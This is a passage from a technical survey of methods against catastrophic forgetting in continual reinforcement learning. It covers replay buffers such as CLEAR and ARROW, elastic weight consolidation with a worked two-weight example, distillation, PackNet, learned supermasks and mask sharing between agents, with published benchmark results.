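The policy loss grows as the current probabilities move away from the stored ones. If the earlier policy went left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, the loss is 0.37 when the current policy gives each direction probability 0.5, and 1.76 when it goes right with probability 0.9. The value loss likewise grows as the current value estimates move away from the stored ones. Both losses have small weights, 0.01 for the policy loss and 0.005 for the value loss, compared with 1 for the main policy loss.

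A stored policy may be poor. If a block ended early, cloning pulls the agent towards the behaviour of a half-trained policy. Rolnick and colleagues argue that better policies make up a growing share of the buffer as training continues, but this is less reassuring when every block is short.

### What CLEAR achieved

Rolnick and colleagues tested CLEAR on a repeating cycle of three tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person 3D environments. The table shows the average reward over the whole run, including periods when the agent was training on another task.

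| Training | Finding objects | Collecting items | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |
| One network, all tasks at once | 32.35 | 8.81 | 20.56 |
| One network, tasks in sequence | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| CLEAR | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| CLEAR without cloning | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
| CLEAR with only replayed experience | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |
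| CLEAR with a small buffer | 30.33 | 8.00 | 18.07 |

One network could learn all three tasks at once without losing performance, so the tasks hardly conflict, and plain sequential training did poorly because of forgetting. CLEAR recovered most of the lost performance, even without behavioral cloning, though it did somewhat less well that way.

The standard buffer held 450 million frames, half of the 900 million in the run. A smaller buffer of 5 million frames, about 1 in 180, did nearly as well, with slightly more forgetting. Rolnick and colleagues suspect the extra forgetting comes from overfitting to the few stored examples.

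When an agent trained only on replayed experience, its performance on each task kept improving while it was acting in a different one. Replay can therefore continue the learning that a task switch interrupted, which matters when blocks are short, and it increases the performance an agent gets from each step of interaction. This works only if the stored experience contains something to learn from. A CT-graph agent that never found the reward during a block would have only failures to replay.

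Rolnick and colleagues inserted a fourth task at different points in the cycle to measure the effect on new tasks. When the agent trained on the usual mix of new and replayed experience, it did equally well on the fourth task whenever the task appeared. Its learning was neither slowed by the fuller buffer nor sped up by the three skills it had retained. When the agent trained only on replayed experience, it did markedly worse the later the fourth task appeared, because that task's data made up a smaller share of the buffer.

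The same replay buffer can prevent forgetting much better in one network than in another. In *Dynamic Dialogue Policy for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Geishauser, van Niekerk and colleagues (2022) used CLEAR to train dialogue agents to help simulated users with hotels, restaurants, trains, taxis and attractions. The agents went through the five topics twice, for 16,000 dialogues, with a buffer of 5,000. A network that gained new input weights for each topic had an average forgetting score of 0.14. A network whose inputs were fixed language-model encodings of written descriptions scored between 0.01 and 0.03, depending on the order of topics. This second network also had a component that chose whether to stay on the user's current topic. Human users rated 77% of their dialogues with it successful, against 45% for the network with the growing input.

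### Choosing what to store

The replay buffer of an off-policy agent usually keeps only the most recent experience. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this protects against forgetting. A simulated car learned perpendicular parking, then diagonal parking at 25° and at 50°, then parallel parking, with 500,000 steps on each. The study compared PPO, which keeps no old experience, with SAC, which had a buffer of a million steps, and with Drama, which learns a model of its environment and trains a PPO policy inside it.

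PPO and Drama lost most of their skill at perpendicular parking as soon as the second task began. SAC's replay buffer delayed this loss until about step 1.25 million, when the buffer had been full for 250,000 steps and only a quarter of its data still came from perpendicular parking. By step 1.5 million, it held no data from that task. When Nolle and colleagues mixed the four tasks at random instead, all three agents did about as well as when they learned each task alone, so one network had enough capacity for all four. No agent learned parallel parking well with the original reward, even when trained on that task alone.

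Isele and Cosgun (2018), in *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, added a long-term memory to the recent one and compared four rules for filling it:

- **Surprise** keeps the experiences where the agent's value estimate was furthest from the reward and next estimate it then saw.
- **Reward** keeps those with the largest returns, positive or negative.
- **Distribution matching** keeps a uniform random sample of everything so far.
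- **Coverage** keeps experiences from as many different states as possible, by discarding those with the most close neighbours in memory.

Distribution matching uses a method called reservoir sampling. Each new experience gets a random number, and the memory keeps the ones with the highest numbers. After $t$ experiences, each has the same chance of being in a memory of size $M$,

$$\min\!\left(1, \frac{M}{t}\right),$$

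no matter when it arrived. This requires no knowledge of how long the stream will be. CLEAR uses the same method when its buffer is full.

Isele and Cosgun tested the rules on simulated road intersections, a grid world and handwritten digits. Distribution matching prevented catastrophic forgetting and consistently performed best. This fits the argument that an agent learns best from the mixture of situations it will be tested on. Selecting experiences by surprise or reward distorts that mixture.

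They found that coverage helps in one case, when a task that got little training is especially important. In one experiment, the car practised a right turn for 2,000 steps and then a six-lane crossing for 25,000. A uniform sample gives the right turn only 7% of the memory, however much it matters. Streams with training blocks of very different lengths could therefore need a different rule. *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* (2026) also questions uniform buffers and includes a real-world robot example designed to be hard for them.

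A long-term memory holds little recent experience. After 10 million steps, an agent with room for 100,000 stores only 1 new step in 100. Isele and Cosgun therefore also kept a small buffer of recent experience, and their agent did worse without it. This buffer may not need much space. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) describes a way of compressing it that performed comparably to a buffer 50 times larger in a simulated pinball game.

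### Replay through a world model

Drama forgot earlier tasks even though it had a world model, a network that predicts the next observation and the reward. Nolle and colleagues suggest this may be because the policy is still specific to the current task even if the model is not. But a world model also forgets if it trains mostly on recent experience, and then the imagined practice it generates no longer covers old tasks.

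In *ARROW*, Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce forgetting by changing the replay buffer and almost nothing in the learning algorithm. Their agent extends DreamerV3, which trains its policy entirely on episodes generated by its world model. DreamerV3 keeps only recent experience. ARROW splits the same amount of memory equally between recent experience and a reservoir sample of all the agent's experience, and draws each training batch from one half or the other with equal probability. Each half holds 512 sequences of 512 steps.

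They tested both agents on six Atari games with little in common and on six visual variants of CoinRun, a platform game. Each task lasted about 1.5 million frames. A score of 0 corresponds to random play, and a score of 1 to ARROW trained on that task alone. Forward transfer here is the change in average performance during a task's training block, relative to single-task training, so −0.19 means 19% lower. The table gives medians over five runs.

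| Stream | Agent | Forgetting | Forward transfer | Average at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | ARROW | 0.12 | −0.19 | 0.55 |
| Atari | DreamerV3 | 2.26 | 0.61 | −0.03 |
| Atari, reversed order | ARROW | 0.26 | −0.09 | 0.81 |
| Atari, reversed order | DreamerV3 | 0.89 | −0.30 | 0.01 |
| CoinRun | ARROW | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| CoinRun | DreamerV3 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| CoinRun, reversed order | ARROW | −0.06 | 0.45 | 1.12 |
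| CoinRun, reversed order | DreamerV3 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.89 |

ARROW forgot much less in every stream. On Atari, DreamerV3 ended at about the level of random play. Its forgetting score could exceed 1 because it did unusually well on Frostbite before losing the skill.

The effect on new tasks is less consistent. On Atari, DreamerV3 learned faster in one task order and ARROW learned faster in the other. On CoinRun, where skills carry over between tasks, DreamerV3 learned faster in both orders. In the original order, it also finished with higher performance despite its forgetting, and it first reached 85% of the best performance that any agent achieved after about 490,000 frames, compared with 1.6 million for ARROW.

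Alyahya and colleagues gave the long-term sample a quarter, half or three quarters of the memory. On Atari in the original order, increasing this share reduced forgetting from 0.34 to 0.12 to 0.02, but it also reduced forward transfer from −0.09 to −0.19 to −0.47. In other streams, the differences were often no larger than the variation between runs.

Alyahya and colleagues also split each Atari block in two and ran the six games twice, for the same total number of frames. On the first pass, forward transfer was about −0.34 for both agents. On the second, it was 0.20 for ARROW and −0.55 for DreamerV3. They caution that the first blocks may have been too short to learn the games, so some of ARROW's gain may come from additional practice. This is still a gain for an agent with short blocks, since a forgetful agent would lose the practice from the first pass.

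ARROW's whole buffer takes about 6.4 gigabytes uncompressed, storing colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. At the same image size, CLEAR's small buffer of 5 million frames would take 61 gigabytes, and its large one 5.5 terabytes. But ARROW also relies on earlier runs on each game alone. Alyahya and colleagues used these to set a reward scale for each game, because the Atari games' rewards differ by a factor of up to 1,000.

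### Deriving the penalty

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, stores no experience. It comes from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, who start from the probability of the weights $\theta$ given the data from two tasks. If the data from task A and task B are independent, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B).$$

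The first term on the right is the loss on task B with its sign reversed, and the last does not depend on the weights. All the information about task A is therefore in $\log p(\theta \mid D_A)$, which is too complicated to compute. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a bell curve centred on $\theta^*_A$, the weights at the end of training on task A. The Fisher information matrix $F$ describes how narrow the curve is in each direction, which is how quickly performance on task A deteriorates when the weights move that way. Training on task B then minimises

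$$L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}(\theta - \theta^*_A)^{\top} F\,(\theta - \theta^*_A),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly to protect task A.

The full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights would need a trillion entries. EWC keeps only the diagonal, with one entry per weight:

$$L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,d_i^{\,2}, \qquad F_i = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x, \theta^*_A)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{2}\right].$$

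Here $d_i$ is how far weight $i$ has moved from its value at the end of task A. The expectation is over task A's inputs $x$ and the outputs $y$ that the network itself would produce. $F_i$ is large if a small change in weight $i$ changes those outputs a lot. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight that pulls it back toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer when $F_i$ is larger.

### The penalty with two weights

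In the two-weight model of forgetting, task A requires output 1 on input (1, 1), and task B requires output 0 on input (1, 0). Training on A ended at weights (0.5, 0.5). Training on B then reduced the output on A to 0.5, although the weights (0, 1) solve both tasks.

If the loss is half the squared error, with noise of variance 1 around each output, the Fisher matrix for an input $x$ is $x x^{\top}$. For task A, this gives

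$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

EWC keeps the two ones on the diagonal. With $\lambda = 1$, training on task B then minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}w_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - 0.5)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_2 - 0.5)^2,$$

and the answer is (0.25, 0.5). The output on A is 0.75 when it should be 1, and the output on B is 0.25 when it should be 0. EWC has halved the forgetting but has also left task B half learned. Changing $\lambda$ does not solve this, because the first weight settles at $0.5\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ and the errors on the two tasks always add up to 0.5. A stronger penalty only moves the error from task A to task B.

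With the full matrix, the penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2$, which depends only on the sum of the weights. The first weight can fall without penalty if the second rises by the same amount, and training reaches (0, 1). Replaying the stored example from task A gives the same loss and therefore the same solution. The diagonal penalty prevents training from reaching this solution because it penalizes changes to each weight separately.

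The order of the tasks also matters. If the agent learns task B first, the weights stay at (0, 0), which already solves it. The Fisher matrix then has a 1 for the first weight and zeros elsewhere, so keeping only the diagonal loses nothing. Training on task A with the penalty leaves the first weight at 0 and raises the second to 1, which solves both tasks. A penalty that treats both weights equally, like L2 in the Continual World comparison, would end at (1/3, 1/3) and solve neither.

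Short blocks cause another problem, because training may stop before it reaches a minimum of the loss, and the bell curve is a good approximation only near a minimum. Suppose training on task A stops at (0.25, 0.25), when the output is 0.5. Even the full Fisher penalty then leads to (0, 0.5) after task B, because a penalty can only preserve what the agent has already learned. Replay still leads to (0, 1), because the stored example includes the correct answer and the agent can keep learning task A from it.

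In larger networks, the diagonal may be a much worse approximation than in the two-weight model. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) compared it with the full matrix for a small network, using a score that is 1 when the two are proportional. The diagonal scored 0.09, and treating all weights as equally important scored 0.01. In the two-weight model, the diagonal scores 0.71. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that most implementations use a crude shortcut instead of computing the diagonal properly.

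A method can keep more information than the diagonal without storing the full matrix. In the two-weight model, the full matrix can be computed from the input $x$, so storing the two numbers in $x$ would be enough. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a similar structure in image-generating networks.

### EWC in agents

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on sets of ten Atari games, which came in random order and could repeat. They scored each game from 0 (random play) to 1 (human level or better) and added up the ten scores. With EWC, the agent learned to play several games. Without the penalty, its total stayed below 1 because it never learned to play more than one game at a time.

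Besides EWC, the agent had a separate replay buffer for each game, and each layer had some parameters used for only one game. The agent had to recognise the current game itself, but telling it which game it was playing improved the results only modestly. The EWC penalty also applied only to games that the agent had already practised for 20 million frames, so it never had to protect barely learned skills.

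EWC did much worse on the four parking tasks. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, an earlier study with PPO, Nolle, Cusack and colleagues (2025) found that EWC reduced forgetting, but the agent still lost its earlier skills and adjusting the settings did not help much. In the 2026 study, success on the first three tasks fell by an average of 0.90 between the end of each task's block and the end of the stream without EWC, and by 0.76 with the best of five EWC settings. Nolle and colleagues also found that stronger penalties reduced performance on the next task before any training on it. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 reduced the advantage over an untrained network from 0.062 to 0.031.

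Results from the 2025 study may help explain why EWC did so little. When Nolle and colleagues trained a network on a single type of parking, the weights with large Fisher values differed from one type to another. When they trained one network on all four types in sequence, the important weights largely remained those for perpendicular parking. A penalty can do little if every task depends on the same weights. In the reversed order, which began with parallel parking, the agent learned none of the tasks. Reusing early weights therefore also seems risky when the first task goes badly.

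EWC is cheap. It needs two extra numbers per weight, the old value and its importance, and a pass over some of the task's data at the end of each block. For a million weights, this is about 8 megabytes, or 8 more for each further task if the agent stores them separately. A later variant called online EWC keeps a single running total,

$$F^{\text{total}} \leftarrow \gamma_{\text{EWC}}\,F^{\text{total}} + F_{\text{new}},$$

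with the most recent weights as the centre, so its memory use stays constant. The factor $\gamma_{\text{EWC}}$, between 0 and 1, makes old importances fade. Unlike CLEAR, both versions need to know when one task ends and another begins.

The larger drawback of weight penalties is slower learning. On Continual World, EWC had negative forward transfer, and a uniform penalty did worse. The slowdown tends to grow with the length of the stream. In the two-weight model, if $k$ earlier tasks each make the first weight equally important at its current value, a new task can move it only $1/(1+k)$ of the way it needs to go, or a tenth of the way after nine tasks. *NORACL* (2026) derives a similar result for a simplified network of fixed size, in which the share of new information that EWC lets the network store falls as a power of the number of tasks. Letting old importances fade slows this decline,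 but the network then forgets the oldest tasks.

### Learning in one network, storing in another

A weight penalty slows learning on the current task because the same network also has to remember earlier tasks. Distillation separates the two jobs by training a second network to copy the outputs of the first.

Progress and Compress, which Schwarz and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a temporary network for the current task and a permanent one for everything learned so far. In the "progress" phase, the temporary network learns the task and can draw on the permanent network's fixed features. In the "compress" phase, the permanent network learns to copy the temporary one, while online EWC protects what it learned before. The penalty therefore does not restrict the temporary network, and the old features may speed up its learning. Memory stays constant, with two networks and one set of importances,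 but each task needs extra training for the copying.

Rolnick and colleagues compared CLEAR with Progress and Compress and with EWC on the same sequence of Atari games, training CLEAR on three quarters new experience and one quarter replay. CLEAR did slightly better than Progress and Compress and much better than EWC, without needing to know the task boundaries. An agent with no protection against forgetting forgot a great deal but relearned quickly when a game returned, and over the whole run it collected more reward than the EWC agent on some games. So when agents are scored on the reward they collect during training, protecting old skills with a penalty can give a worse result than no protection.

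He, Li and colleagues (*Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning*, 2026) split learning from storage completely. They train a separate PPO policy, the teacher, on each robot task and record its behaviour. A single student network then learns to reproduce the actions in these recordings and in a small selection from earlier teachers. The selection favours whole episodes that differ from one another, a form of the coverage rule, and keeps less than 10% of the recordings. The student is divided into modules called experts, and it gets new ones when all the existing experts in a layer are heavily used.

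They tested this on 25 Meta-World tasks, which arrived in five groups of five. The teachers succeeded 81.6% of the time on average. The table shows the students' final success rates and how much their success on each earlier group changed after they first learned it.

| Student | Final success | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Policy consolidation | 69.4% | +2.3 points |
| Without new experts | 57.2% | −11.0 points |
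| Without replay | 28.0% | −51.3 points |
| EWC | 35.9% | −37.9 points |
| No protection | 26.1% | −55.3 points |
| A separate student for each group | 62.8% | – |

Replay accounted for most of the improvement, since adding experts without it hardly helped. In a smaller test, ten of about 120 recorded episodes were enough to preserve most of an old skill. On CW20, the student succeeded 93.2% of the time, about as often as separate students (93.3%). EWC reached only 18.3% there, versus 60% in Wołczyk and colleagues' comparison, where each task had its own output head. The separate heads may explain some of the difference, but the training methods also differed.

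The student never practises in the environment, so only the teachers use environment steps. Training them took 103 million steps for the 25 tasks, about 4 million each, and 54.5 hours on four graphics cards. Copying them into the student took another 8.6 hours on two cards. He et al. report positive forward transfer of 0.18 on CW20, but this measures how fast the student learns from recordings. Each teacher learns its task from scratch, so consolidation does not shorten the time an agent needs in a new environment. If a block ends before the teacher has learned the task, the student can only copy a poor policy.

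## Masks that give each task its own part of the network

A weight penalty does little when every task depends on the same weights, as Nolle and colleagues found on their parking tasks. Parameter isolation avoids this conflict by giving each task a set of weights, or a way of using them, that later training cannot change. The agent keeps a mask for each task that switches individual weights on or off. Some methods train the weights and freeze some of them after each task, while others learn only the masks and never train the weights.

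### Train, prune, freeze

PackNet forgot nothing in the Continual World comparison, but it began as a method for image classifiers. Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, add each new task to a network in four steps:

1. Train the free weights on the new task, while the frozen weights from earlier tasks also contribute to the output.
2. In each layer, set the smallest 50% or 75% of the newly trained weights to zero.
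3. Briefly retrain the new weights that remain, to repair the damage from pruning.
4. Freeze those weights permanently. The zeroed ones are free for the next task.

To perform an old task, the network switches off every weight added for later tasks, so it computes exactly what it did when training on the old task ended.

Mallya and Lazebnik started with a network trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and added tasks on birds, cars and flowers. Pruning half of the weights raised the ImageNet error from 28.4% to 29.3%, where it stayed as they added the other tasks. The errors on birds, cars and flowers averaged 25.7%, 18.1% and 10.1%, compared with 22.6%, 14.0% and 8.7% for separate networks. The shared network took up 595 MB, versus 2,173 MB for four separate networks.

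Each added task leaves fewer free weights for the next, though. Of about 134 million weights, ImageNet kept 67 million, the next task about 17 million and the one after that about 13 million. At this rate the tenth added task would keep 1.3 million. Later tasks can also use all the frozen weights, but this did not fully make up for having fewer of their own. The error on cars was 16.0% when it was the first task added, 18.3% when it was the second and 19.9% when it was the third. Mallya and Lazebnik recommend adding the hardest or least related task first, but an agent in a task stream usually can't choose the order.

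Pruning and retraining also make training take about 1.5 times as long as simple fine-tuning. If the retraining needs fresh experience, it uses up part of the block.

Frozen weights can also interfere with later tasks. In the two-weight model, task A requires output 1 on input (1, 1), and training stops at weights (0.5, 0.5). If pruning removes the second weight, PackNet retrains the first weight to 1 and freezes it. Task B requires output 0 on input (1, 0), but the output is now 1, and the free second weight can't change it because that weight's input is zero. If pruning removes the first weight instead, retraining ends at (0, 1), which solves both tasks. The two weights are the same size, so the pruning rule doesn't favor either. Larger networks have many more ways to compensate for a bad frozen weight, but PackNet never lets a later task switch one off.

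### Learning the mask instead of the weights

*Supermasks in Superposition* (Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) uses a shared network, called the backbone, whose random weights never change. Every weight in a layer is either $+c$ or $-c$, where $c$ is a constant. A network with $n$ weights contains $2^n$ subnetworks, and earlier researchers had found that some of them perform well on complex tasks with untrained weights. A mask that selects one of these high-performing subnetworks is called a supermask.

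To find one, the learner gives each weight $w_i$ a score $s_i$. In the simplest version, a score above 0 switches the weight on:

$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and the network computes its output with $w_i m_i$ in place of $w_i$. Other versions switch on a fixed percentage of weights, those with the highest scores.

Ordinary training cannot adjust these scores. It works by asking how a tiny change in a number would change the loss $L$, and a tiny change in a score almost never moves it across the threshold. The answer is therefore zero nearly everywhere. The straight-through estimator solves this by treating the threshold as if it passed changes through unaltered, but only when computing the updates. The update for each score is then

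$$\Delta s_i = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial (w_i m_i)}\,w_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

For example, suppose both backbone weights in the two-weight model are 1 and their scores for task A start at 0.2 and 0.1. Both weights are on, so the output on (1, 1) is 2, which is 1 too high. With a learning rate of 0.15, one update lowers the scores to 0.05 and −0.05, which switches off the second weight and makes the output correct. The score of a weight that is off still gets updated, so the weight can switch back on. If both scores had fallen below 0, the output would have been too low and the next update would have raised them.

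Task B gets its own scores, which only have to switch the first weight off. Masks also work when tasks interfere. If two tasks require outputs 1 and 0 for the same input (1, 0), one mask keeps the first weight on and the other switches it off. This works only if the agent knows which mask to use.

### Independent masks for agents

Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues adapted learned masks to reinforcement learning. Their basic method, which learns each mask independently, works as follows:

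1. Draw the backbone weights at random and freeze them.
2. When a task begins, create a new random set of scores for it.
3. Act with the masked network for a short stretch, compute the usual reinforcement-learning loss, and use it to update only this task's scores.
4. Repeat step 3 until the block ends, then store the scores or just the mask.
5. When an old task returns, load its mask.

Forgetting is zero by construction, because the policy for task $i$ depends only on the backbone and the mask for task $i$, and training on another task changes neither. Apart from noise in the tests, performance on task $i$ is the same at the end of the stream as at the end of its block, however long the stream is and however much the tasks differ.

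Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues tested the agent regularly on all tasks, including future ones, and added up the results over the stream. On CT8, the eight-leaf CT-graph, they tested 20 times per block, so an agent that solved each task immediately and forgot nothing would score about 720, and one that could solve only the current task would score about 160. The table gives means and 95% confidence intervals. All agents in the table use PPO, and the EWC agent has a separate output head for each task.

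| Stream | Runs | Plain PPO | EWC | Independent masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT8 | 5 | 147 ± 14 | 661 ± 64 | 701 ± 6 |
| 12 CT-graph tasks | 5 | 378 ± 22 | 1,565 ± 92 | 1,535 ± 10 |
| 10 grid-navigation tasks | 5 | 299 ± 24 | 959 ± 141 | 1,380 ± 52 |
| CW10, binary masks | 3 | 54 ± 72 | 9 ± 13 | 20 ± 51 |
| CW10, continuous masks | 3 | 54 ± 72 | 9 ± 13 | 247 ± 157 |

Masks did far better than plain PPO on the first three streams. Their advantage over EWC is less certain on the CT-graph. The EWC interval on CT8 (597 to 725) includes the masks' score, and EWC had a slightly higher mean on the 12-task stream. Results with masks varied much less from run to run. On the grid-navigation tasks, masks were clearly better than EWC.

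Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues also tested masks on ProcGen, a set of video games that generate new levels automatically. The agents went through six games five times, training for 5 million steps on each game per pass. They trained on 200 levels of each game, and the tests included levels they had never seen. Over three runs, independent masks scored 12,222 ± 6,064 on the test levels, compared with 8,448 ± 2,286 for CLEAR, 3,832 ± 1,258 for online EWC and 2,818 ± 1,214 for an agent with no protection. The intervals for masks and CLEAR overlap, and their means on the training levels were close (12,463 and 11,706). The mask agent also knew which game it was playing, which CLEAR does not need to know.

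### Why binary masks failed on the robot

On CW10, the ten robot-arm tasks from Continual World, agents with binary masks reached 50% success on only one task. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues then tried continuous masks, which multiply each weight by its score if the score is above 0 and set the weight to 0 otherwise. These agents reached 50% on nine of the ten.

Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues suspect that the hard threshold makes the loss harder to optimise when both the inputs and the outputs are continuous. They did not test this explanation, but it seems plausible. In the CT-graph, the agent only has to give the correct one of three actions the highest probability. To control a robot arm, it has to produce outputs of the right size, and a binary mask can change an output only in jumps, by adding or removing connections of fixed strength. A continuous mask can adjust the strength of each connection,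 though it cannot reverse its sign.

The difference between 20 and 247 is large, but it comes from three runs, and the interval of 20 ± 51 includes impossible negative totals. Even the continuous masks fell well short of the roughly 550 that an agent would get by solving each task immediately and retaining it. They also had about 10 million steps per task, ten times the number in the original benchmark.

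### How much storage masks take

A binary mask needs one bit per weight. For a network with a million weights, this is 125 kB, while a copy of the weights at 32 bits each takes 4 MB. Over eight tasks, the totals are:

| What the agent stores | Per task | Eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 4 MB | 32 MB |
| Continuous masks, or the scores themselves | 4 MB | 32 MB |
| Scores rounded to −1, 0 or 1 | 250 kB | 2 MB |
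| Binary masks | 125 kB | 1 MB |
| PackNet, including its trained weights | – | 4.4 MB |

The random backbone adds almost nothing to storage, since the agent can regenerate it from its random seed. PackNet has to store its trained weights, but its masks take less space than eight separate binary masks. After PackNet assigns a weight to a task, all later tasks use that weight too, so PackNet only needs to record which task it was assigned to. With eight tasks, this takes 3 bits per weight.

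Binary masks can save a lot of storage without much loss of accuracy. On a stream of image-classification tasks made from ImageNet, Wortsman and colleagues compared masks with a separate trained network for each task. The separate networks averaged 92.6% accuracy and took 10.2 GB. Masks averaged 89.6% with 195 MB, and 86.4% with 65.5 MB, less than the 102 MB that a single trained network takes.

Continuous masks don't have this advantage. An agent that needs them, as in the robot tasks, stores as many numbers as it would with a separate network for each task, which would also prevent forgetting.

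The storage saving also disappears for methods that learn a new task from a weighted sum of old scores, unless they compress the scores. *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (Nath, D'Souza and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a stream of 28 CT-graph tasks, with 109,600 scores per task. Full-precision scores took 428 KiB per task and gave an average performance of 0.941 over the stream. Keeping only the sign of each score took 13.4 KiB and gave 0.750, while rounding each score to −1, 0 or 1 took 26.8 KiB and gave 0.935.

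Keeping only the sign of each score discards how strongly each old task favoured a weight. Suppose three old tasks gave a weight scores of 3, −0.1 and −0.1. The scores sum to 2.8, so the weight stays on, but their signs sum to −1, which switches it off. Setting small scores to 0 before taking the signs makes the sum 1, so the weight stays on.

Rounding small scores to zero also switches off some weights that an old policy was using, so the agent no longer performs the old task with exactly the mask it trained. Forgetting rose from 0 to 0.041 in this experiment.

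### Nothing carries over

Learning each mask independently protects old skills but does not speed up the learning of new ones. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues tested this approach on CT8, where the agent learned when to wait and when to branch separately for each of the eight tasks. To reach 75% of the best possible performance, it took about 20,000, 28,000, 21,000, 20,000, 25,000, 30,000, 28,000 and 21,000 steps.

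CT8's blocks of 102,400 steps leave plenty of time for this. With blocks of 10,000 steps, the agent would not reach the threshold on any task and would store eight unfinished policies. If the agent had stored its scores and the tasks returned, it could resume training on each one and reach the threshold in about three visits, assuming partial progress adds up.

Some tasks may be too hard to learn from scratch. In another stream, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues used trees with two, three, four and five forks on each path, with two tasks of each size. With five forks, an agent acting at random finds the reward about once in 177,147 episodes. Independent masks learned only the four tasks with two or three forks, whereas a version that started from a combination of old masks learned all eight.

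PackNet carries some learning over to later tasks because they build on the frozen weights. In Continual World, its forward transfer was about the same as that of plain fine-tuning.

### Finding the right mask without a label

Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues told the agent which task it was doing, both in training and in tests. An agent without this information has to infer the task from experience.

Wortsman and colleagues do this for image classifiers by looking for the mask that gives the most confident answer. They measure uncertainty by entropy,

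$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the network gives to answer $j$. With two possible answers, the entropy is 0.69 if both have probability 0.5, and 0.33 if one has probability 0.9. A network with $k$ masks could try each in turn, but this becomes slow when there are thousands. The faster method starts by blending all the masks, giving each a weight $\alpha_i = 1/k$. It then computes how the entropy would change if each weight rose slightly and chooses the mask that would reduce it fastest:

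$$\arg\max_i\left(-\frac{\partial H}{\partial \alpha_i}\right).$$

This takes a single gradient computation, however many masks there are. It was often enough to identify the right mask among those for 2,500 tasks, each of which shuffled the pixels of handwritten digits in a different way. A more careful version discards half the candidate masks at each step, so it needs about 12 steps for 2,500 tasks. If no mask stands out from the others, the method assumes the task is new and creates a mask for it. It can therefore learn without any information about tasks, even during training.

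Inferring the task is harder for agents, because confidence may not distinguish between their tasks. In CT8, all eight tasks show the same images, and an agent using a well-trained mask for the wrong leaf would walk there just as confidently as one using the right mask, so only the reward can tell it which mask is right. An agent with eight good masks could try one per episode until it found the right one, which would take far fewer episodes than relearning the task. Having to infer the task can hurt performance more in other settings. The OWL agent did clearly worse in the mazes when it had to choose a head itself.

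Another approach compares samples of experience. Nath and colleagues turn the states, actions and rewards from a task into a vector that represents the task. They match a batch of recent steps to 50 fixed reference points as closely as possible, and record how far and in which direction each reference point would have to move to meet its matches. Tasks that produce similar experience get similar vectors. In their CT-graph runs, the agent updated this vector every 512 steps, or 1% of a block.

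Nath and colleagues use the fingerprints to select old masks to reuse, but their agent still has access to the task boundaries. To recognise a returning task, an agent would also need a threshold for how similar two fingerprints must be to count as the same task. In CT8, the fingerprints would carry little information about the task until the agent started to reach leaves.

### Sending masks between agents

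If several agents share the same random backbone, a mask that one of them learned works in all the others. An agent can add a received mask to its collection without disturbing any other task, which it could not do with a full set of trained weights. Nath, Peridis and colleagues (2023), in *Sharing Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Knowledge via Modulating Masks*, built a system of this kind with no central controller. An agent asks for help when its task changes, and at intervals while it is learning:

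1. It sends the other agents the identity of its task and its current performance.
2. Agents that have seen the task and do at least 10% better reply with their own performance.
3. It asks the best of these agents for its mask.
4. That agent sends the mask, and the first agent continues training from there.

Nath and colleagues tested this on 16 CT-graph tasks with groups of 1, 4 and 12 agents, running each group size five times. Each agent trained for 64 blocks of 12,800 steps, with the task for each block chosen at random, so it saw each task about four times. The ratio of a group's performance to a lone agent's peaked early in training, at about the number of agents in the group. Groups also reached performance levels above about 30% faster than the lone agent, mostly by a factor larger than the number of agents. Sharing helped less on a set of only three grid-navigation tasks, although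 the group of 12 avoided the poor solutions in which the lone agent and the group of four got stuck.

The saving in samples is mostly per agent. A lone agent takes about 819,000 steps in 64 blocks, and 12 agents together take about 9.8 million. If the group learns 12 times as fast, it uses the same total experience as the lone agent. It saves experience overall only if the speed-up is greater than the number of agents, which can happen when one agent finds a rare reward by luck and the others don't have to search for it. The saving per agent may still matter most when blocks are short, because an agent whose task another agent has already mastered can start with a good policy and use the whole block to improve it.

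The system also tolerates poor connections. An agent received about 28 masks over a run when every connection worked and still received about 16 when 95% of its connection attempts failed, because it kept learning and tried again later. The group's performance suffered badly only when communication stopped completely.

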